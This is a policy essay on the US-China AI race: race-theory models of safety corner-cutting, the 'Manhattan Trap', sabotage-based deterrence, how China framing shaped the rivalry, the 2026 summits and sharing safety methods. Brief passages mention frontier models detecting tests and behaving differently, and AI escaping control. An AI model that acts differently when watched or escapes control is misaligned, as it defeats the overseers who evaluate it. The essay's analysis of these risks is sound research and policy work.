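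| Time that full precautions take | 7-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 29% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 years | 12% | 20% | 40% |

Halving enmity would double each figure, up to 100%. The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. But they show why people who agree about the race can disagree about Anthropic's proposed lead. That lead would be more than enough if making AI safe took an extra year, as Amodei's essays suggest it might. Lifland thinks it would take many years, in which case even a 24-month lead would be far too short.

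Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but rivals in the real race probably differ. The leader has to prevent each of them from undercutting it on safety, so the rival with the smallest ratio of gap to enmity sets the limit. Suppose full precautions take a year, a Chinese rival is seven months behind with an enmity of 0.9, and an American rival is two months behind with an enmity of 0.4. Against the Chinese rival alone, the leader could be 65% safe, but the American rival limits it to 42%. Extending the lead over the Chinese rival to 24 months would leave that limit at 42%.

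Amodei has good reason to want a law that covers every American frontier company. If all of them had to take the same precautions, none could get ahead of the others by skipping them, and the time they could spend on precautions would depend on the lead over China. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also wants to pace development, which should make such a law easier to agree on.

### What teams know about each other

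Armstrong and colleagues also compared races that differ in how much teams know about capability. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| Importance of skill (μ) and enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
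|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know nothing. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it has less reason to try. A team that knows it is weak will take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close will cut its precautions to stay ahead.

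If this model is right, publishing estimates of China's lag does more harm than good on average. A developer can respond to a big lead by taking more care only if it knows about the lead, but the same estimates can also show that the lead is small, which encourages it to take less care. Secrecy can do harm too, by making agreements harder to reach. The model assumes that teams never make agreements, so it can't show whether inspections would help to enforce one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager returned to the subject in 2024, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

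Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, because the second-best team is then likely to be closer to the leader. If every team has full information and μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

### When safer technology makes teams race harder

Safety research can change how hard teams compete. Robert Trager and co-authors have studied such races, and a small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model produces this effect.

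Suppose researchers find a technique that every team can use at no cost and that prevents 20% of the disasters a completely careless team would otherwise cause. If A kept its safety level at 0.6, the chance of disaster would fall from 40% to 32%. But the technique also makes recklessness less dangerous for B, so B has more to gain by undercutting A on safety. To keep B from trying, A has to cut its safety level to 0.35, which raises the chance of disaster to 52%, higher than it was without the technique.

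In this example, a much better technique, one that prevents more than about 43% of a careless team's disasters, would still make the race safer than it was at the start. A technique that makes precautions faster would also help. If full precautions took half as long, A's lead would leave time for twice as many of them, enough for complete safety. In a close race, safety research that saves developers time therefore looks like a better investment than research that only makes carelessness less dangerous.

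### Which measures survive a race

All these results assume that precautions slow a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* pointed out that if AI has to be safe to be effective, teams will have a reason to be safe, at least in some respects. In that case a precaution adds to a team's score, so even a selfish team will take it.

| Measure | Who benefits most | Would a developer do it anyway in a close race? |
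|---|---|---|
| Reducing everyday errors | Customers, who pay for it | Yes |
| Stopping strangers from hijacking a customer's AI agent | Customers | Mostly |
| Guarding model weights | The developer and its country | Partly, but less than the country needs |
| Monitoring agents inside the company | The developer and outsiders | Partly, especially after an accident |
| Refusing to help strangers make weapons | Outsiders | Only if it costs little |
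| Looking for rare ways to lose control of a model | Everyone, including rivals | Only if it costs little |
| Reporting accidents in public | Other companies and the public | Rarely |
| Waiting before using a new model for research | Everyone, including rivals | Rarely |

The length of the delay matters as well as who benefits. Alexander estimated that SB 53 and similar bills delay developers by only a few days, so a race gives them little reason to skip such rules. A wait of 60 to 90 days is far more tempting to skip.

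Companies also do more to protect outsiders than the table predicts. Moonshot cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities even though it was behind in the race. It may have been worried about regulators or its reputation, or its staff may not have wanted to help criminals. The table leaves out all of these motives.

Competition may also lead developers to provide only the kinds of safety that customers can see. Rendall and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning rewards a model for doing what its trainer wants, but the model's reasons for doing so remain largely unknown. Frontier models can often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A developer could sell a model that always satisfies customers without knowing how it would act if it had a chance to escape control.

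This weakens the competitiveness argument for regulation. Companies will adopt the measures that most clearly help them compete even if no law requires it, and most of the measures that do need a law slow them down or protect someone else. Common testing standards and security for model weights are exceptions, because companies benefit from both but would provide too little of either on their own.

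### The Manhattan Trap

A long lead could also be dangerous in itself. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2025) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those beliefs are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

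If China's leaders believed that, they would see an American project as a threat to their country's existence. They might attack data centers or chip factories before the Americans finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike they hoped would not start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for Washington to avoid this. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no need to race. Washington might hide the project, which would be very hard at that scale. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, which it would think only if the race were close.

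The possibility of an attack counts against Anthropic's argument, because the long lead that gives American developers time for safety also gives China the most reason to attack. A close race would make an attack less likely but leave no time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman identify two more dangers. An AI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and researchers would have little time to learn how to control it because it would have to improve very quickly to outrun every rival. Even if they did keep control, the few people in charge of the AI would have as great an advantage over Congress, the courts and the American military as over China, so a country that raced to protect its democracy might lose it as a result of winning.

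### Whether restraint is rational

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do best if neither raced. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. Their illustrative payoffs for one country are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why they think even very imperfect inspections could work. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their case, suggests watching energy use and large data centers, auditing how companies use compute, and building checks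 into chips.

The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone and winning. A government that expected to control superintelligence and keep its democracy might put that value at 9. It should then hold back only if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. If it put the value at 11, it would race whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even though both would be better off if neither did.

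Katzke and Futerman give an example of a country that would rationally race. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. An agreement would dissuade it only by lowering the chance that China builds one to below 10%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

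Anthropic could answer that it isn't proposing this kind of race. Its paper says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it instead describes an ongoing contest for advantage. If no single breakthrough decides the contest, China has less reason to attack, and the Manhattan Trap argument is much weaker. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But Anthropic also expects AI to change the balance of power among nations by about 2028, so the distinction might not reassure Beijing.

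Verification may be harder than Katzke and Futerman hoped. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI development. The companies most likely to build superintelligence now sell AI to businesses and use their best models to help develop the next ones, so an inspector would have trouble telling where the ordinary work ended. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would also be harder if developers could split training across many sites or needed far less compute. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

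### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries should deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence. A country that tried would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, perhaps with attacks on its data centers. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They feared that without such restraint, officials would "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. In the race model, those officials would have an enmity close to 1.

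Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, but this kind requires a country to act before its rival finishes its AI project. The country must notice that the project is nearing a dangerous point, be able to disable it, and do so without starting a war. Rendall and colleagues see problems with each requirement. Inspectors can't count AI as they count missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to disable a project. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power to stop something that looks harmless. They cite several replies to the proposal, including Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

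They don't rule out an attack, however. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly. Sabotage could therefore be too unreliable to prevent a race but still likely enough to start a war.

Deterrence would also conflict with some of the measures that protect the American lead. A data center secure enough to keep out Chinese spies would also keep out Chinese saboteurs, leaving Beijing with more violent options. A comfortably large lead might be what a rival had promised to prevent. Even if the threat worked, it would deter a country only from moving too fast, not from moving slowly but carelessly.

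Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if treaties and moratoriums fail. If it did, whichever country built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it. The race model implies that the best results to share would be those that make precautions quicker, because both countries could then be more careful without either falling behind.

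## Whether national-security framing has hardened the rivalry with China

Joint research on AI safety depends on the American and Chinese governments being willing to cooperate, and some scholars worry that the competitiveness argument makes them less willing. In their account, advocates present safety as a way to beat China, and American officials adopt that goal but drop much of the concern for safety. Officials in Beijing then treat American safety proposals as attempts to hold China back, which makes cooperation harder. Any of these claims could be false, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

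### The case against race rhetoric

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made an early version of the case in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They considered the dangers of an actual race to develop AI and of merely describing AI development as a race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict might rise, and they looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that might encourage collaboration.

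Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, wrote in 2025 that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close, that China's leaders had not made it a national priority, and that nobody had found signs of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They accepted that there was a race to AGI, but thought it was between American companies.

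Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports similar evidence from the spring of 2026. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. The article draws on a paper that its writer produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent confirmation. Both articles also infer Chinese leaders' aims mainly from what those leaders publish. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that Beijing's internal debates are opaque, so outsiders have to work from public messages and successive versions of the rules.

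The evidence may also be going out of date. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence and shared a strong interest in it. If China's leaders do start racing, it will be hard to tell whether they are responding to American rhetoric or to American models.

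In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published on the legal site Lawfare, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute the idea of an AI race. They say AI has no finish line like the Moon in the space race, so neither country can win in a lasting way without crippling the other. They also think speeding up can help the rival. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, when it released the model in September 2024. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released its own, R1.

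Arbel and Tokson fear that talk of a race can start one through a security dilemma. Each country takes steps it considers defensive, the other sees them as threats and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, rhetoric that increased enmity would also make the winner less careful, even if its lead stayed the same.

Their argument is weakest on recursive self-improvement, which could turn a small lead into a lasting one. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity to prevent this. Amodei's observation that AI sped up its own development in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that.

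The claim that there is no finish line also undermines part of the competitiveness argument. If a temporary lead brings little reward, a safety rule that causes a few days' delay does almost no harm, but helping America stay ahead is also a poor reason to adopt it. Even so, Arbel and Tokson want the United States to lead by offering the most capable, reliable and safe AI, which is close to the competitiveness argument without the idea of a race.

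### Who brought China into the safety debate

Companies that wanted fewer rules were warning about China long before the current safety bills. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". Advocates who say that safety helps America compete are often responding to such warnings rather than raising the subject of China themselves.

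People worried about AI's dangers helped spread the idea of a decisive contest. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay is one example. In another essay that year, Amodei described an "entente strategy", in which a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military. Chinese leaders probably would not see this as a safety proposal.

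Funding also connected the two causes. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, helped fund RAND and Georgetown's CSET, and several officials who worked on the October 2022 chip controls had come from CSET. Transformer has little reason to exaggerate this connection, because its main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving.

The first claim is therefore true of some safety advocates, but not all. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 asked for binding standards and never mentioned China.

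### What American officials took from the argument

Officials' behavior broadly fits the second claim. By December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip measures in the defense bill, while talks on a safety bill had stalled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent redefined safety as part of the contest, writing in a post on X quoted by Transformer that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

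This doesn't show that safety advocates caused the pattern, since some policymakers may already have wanted to beat China. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes talk of an AI cold war largely to officials and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security because it has both civilian and military uses.

Officials have also adopted some safety measures, including the June order on early access to models. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) treats the order as a major policy change, but alarm about hacking explains it better than anything advocates said about China.

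U.S. officials have not acted consistently as if they were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. An administration that fully believed in a race to superintelligence would probably not have let its rival buy chips that help it compete.

### How Beijing answered Amodei

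Amodei's September essay is the best test of the third claim, because in it he asked for both slower development and tighter limits on China's access to chips. Chinese officials had already complained about American policy. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) carried a protest from the commerce ministry on September 10, two days before the essay appeared.

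China responded two days after the essay was published. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The commerce ministry's role is a little uncertain, since ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) and The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) attribute the official reply to the foreign ministry. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said fearmongering and confrontation would hamper global AI governance.

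The state-run Global Times gathered experts to criticize the essay. One of them, whom Stan identifies as the technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang, called Amodei's rhetoric "inappropriate," "hostile," and "groundless" in a version of the report that People's Daily Online reprinted as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang mainly objected that Amodei proposed to slow China down and widen the American lead while admitting he would eventually need China's cooperation to pace AI.

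That complaint is reasonable, because Beijing has little reason to join an arrangement whose author wants China to stay behind. Salib also expected China to refuse such a deal. Another of the experts, Liu Shaoshan, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". The Takshashila Institution made a similar point about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

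The Global Times' next article suggests that an advocate might get a hostile response even after leaving out the chip controls. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who thought Amodei's call to slow down and House Speaker Mike Johnson's refusal to do so were both meant to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

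If Chinese commentators see containment in both slowing down and speeding up, more careful wording from safety advocates would probably not have changed their minds. State media also write partly to influence readers, and these articles appeared just before Xi was due in Washington, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese officials think in private.

The Chinese government also added loss of control over AI to its safety framework in the same month that state media attacked Amodei. Chinese officials can evidently worry about uncontrolled AI while rejecting an American's plan for dealing with it. The framework doesn't show how much delay they would accept to reduce the risk.

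American talk of dominance may hurt Chinese advocates of AI safety. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who wanted guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it suggests that rhetoric in one country can weaken advocates of caution in the other. The line came from an administration that dislikes talk of AI safety, so it is hard to blame safety advocates for it.

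### The US–China talks of 2026

Cooperation on AI increased in 2026, which is the main evidence against the fourth claim.

 

Bessent proposed incident alerts eight days after Amodei's essay. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi visited the White House on September 24 and urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs.

In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had dismissed those calls despite the progress at the summit. Later that month, Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported another protest from China's commerce ministry.

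BigGo Finance reported that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third summit of the year, and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. According to Lawder and Chiacu, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. He said this had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

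| 2026 | Steps toward cooperation | Friction at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| September | Bessent proposes incident alerts, and Xi calls for human control of AI | Chinese state media attack Amodei's essay, and Trump resists curbs |
| October | Bessent says more cooperation is desirable | Trump rejects working with China on safety, and Beijing protests against sanctions |
| November | The presidents agree on "minimum guardrails" and on human involvement in major military actions | Washington tightens chip controls three days before the summit |

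The agreements contain little detail. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work. The understanding builds on one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new version covers more kinds of military action, but nobody has said how either country would check the other's compliance.

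In Shenzhen, Trump was more reluctant than Xi to cooperate on AI safety. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to address AI's security risks together. Xi's position may be partly strategic, because limits on the most advanced AI would slow the leading country more than the one behind it. An American official could suspect Chinese safety proposals for the same reason that Chinese experts suspected Amodei's.

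Rivalry has blocked some lower-level contacts. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the United States weakened prospects for cooperation by leaving Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes and by putting the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Presidents can still meet after such decisions, but researchers may find it much harder to work together.

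### What else drives the rivalry

The two countries would be rivals in AI even if no safety advocate had ever mentioned China. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Washington restricted sales to the telecom company Huawei in 2019, years before most legislators had heard of AI safety. The two militaries also have to plan for a possible war over Taiwan. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* criticizes the usual story of the race but accepts that the competition is real.

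Chip controls probably harden the rivalry more than rhetoric does. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which harsher American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The Biden administration cited Chinese military modernization and human rights abuses when it imposed its controls in 2022. The latest tightening came after a spying scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. Neither reason depends on the claim that safety rules help America win.

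People from the safety world helped create the controls, though, so the controls are not a completely separate cause. Jason Matheny, one of the officials Transformer connects to the 2022 rules, had researched threats to human survival at Oxford. But those officials contributed by making policy, and they might have made the same policy without ever publicly calling safety a competitive advantage.

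The framing itself has therefore probably added little to the overall rivalry. But it could make it harder for Chinese officials to support American safety proposals and for American scientists to defend joint projects.

### Whether to share safety methods

If better safety methods help America win, as the competitiveness argument claims, America has a reason to keep them from China. But an accident in China could harm Americans, so Americans would be safer if Chinese developers had the same methods.

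Counting only months of lead misses the benefit of sharing safety methods with China. Suppose an accident in China would set both countries back six months. The American lead would be unchanged, so someone who cared only about the lead would see no benefit in helping China prevent the accident, and would refuse to share a method if doing so gave China even one day's advantage. Someone who also cared about deaths and damage would usually share it.

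American officials faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could set one off without authorization. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described American safeguards in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt its own. He explained the general idea and kept the designs secret. In 1971 the two countries agreed to keep improving their safeguards and to notify each other of accidents that might start a nuclear war.

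They did this during an arms race, which suggests that rivals can share some safety ideas without first becoming friends. It is less clear how much the American example influenced Soviet engineers, who had their own reasons to prevent unauthorized launches.

Ideas would be harder to separate from designs in AI. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but a method that makes a model follow instructions, such as training on human feedback, also makes it more useful to customers and armies. The general idea is also often the valuable part, because a capable team can work out the rest.

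| What the United States could share | What China would gain in the competition | How both countries would be safer |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI incidents | Very little | More time to stop an agent that spreads across borders |
| Tests for loss of control | Some help in finding faults | Developers could spot dangerous models earlier |
| Ways to guard model weights | Better protection from American spies | Criminals would find models harder to steal |
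| Training methods that make models obey | Possibly a lot | Fewer models would act against their developers' wishes |

Warnings and tests are easier to justify sharing than training methods, which are the hardest, though Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy and make joint safety research much harder. If officials came to think of all safety research as a national asset, they might restrict even work that researchers now publish freely.

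### Terms that both governments could accept

Advocates of AI safety defend talking about China on practical grounds. Many policymakers will reject a safety rule unless someone can explain why it won't give China the lead, and if advocates avoid the subject, only their opponents will discuss it. Samm Sacks told Transformer it was "an open secret" in Washington that almost any proposal can succeed once someone links it to China.

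 If advocates say nothing about China, only their opponents will.

The defense is better for some statements than for others. Telling a senator that a test would delay American companies by only a few days answers the objection without threatening anyone, and that claim is easier to support with evidence than the claim that safety will help America dominate China. The claim about dominance also invites Beijing to oppose the same measure.

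Some proposals appeal to both governments' interests. Two days before Amodei's essay, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that the two countries jointly define urgent safety concerns and share AI research, to help keep AI under human control while they compete. Chinese leaders also want AI to stay under the Communist Party's control.

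Incident alerts are probably the easiest proposal to defend in both capitals. A warning from Beijing would give American companies more time to protect their networks, and a warning from Washington would do the same for Chinese companies. Garekar reported in September that significant global cooperation looked unlikely before a major incident, so even a modest alert system would be an advance.

Chip controls will be unattractive to Beijing however advocates describe them. Advocates who want both the controls and a pacing agreement could negotiate them separately, as Bessent did when he kept chips out of his talks on incident alerts. They could also offer to relax some controls in exchange for limits that inspectors can verify, though that would give up part of the lead they hoped to protect.
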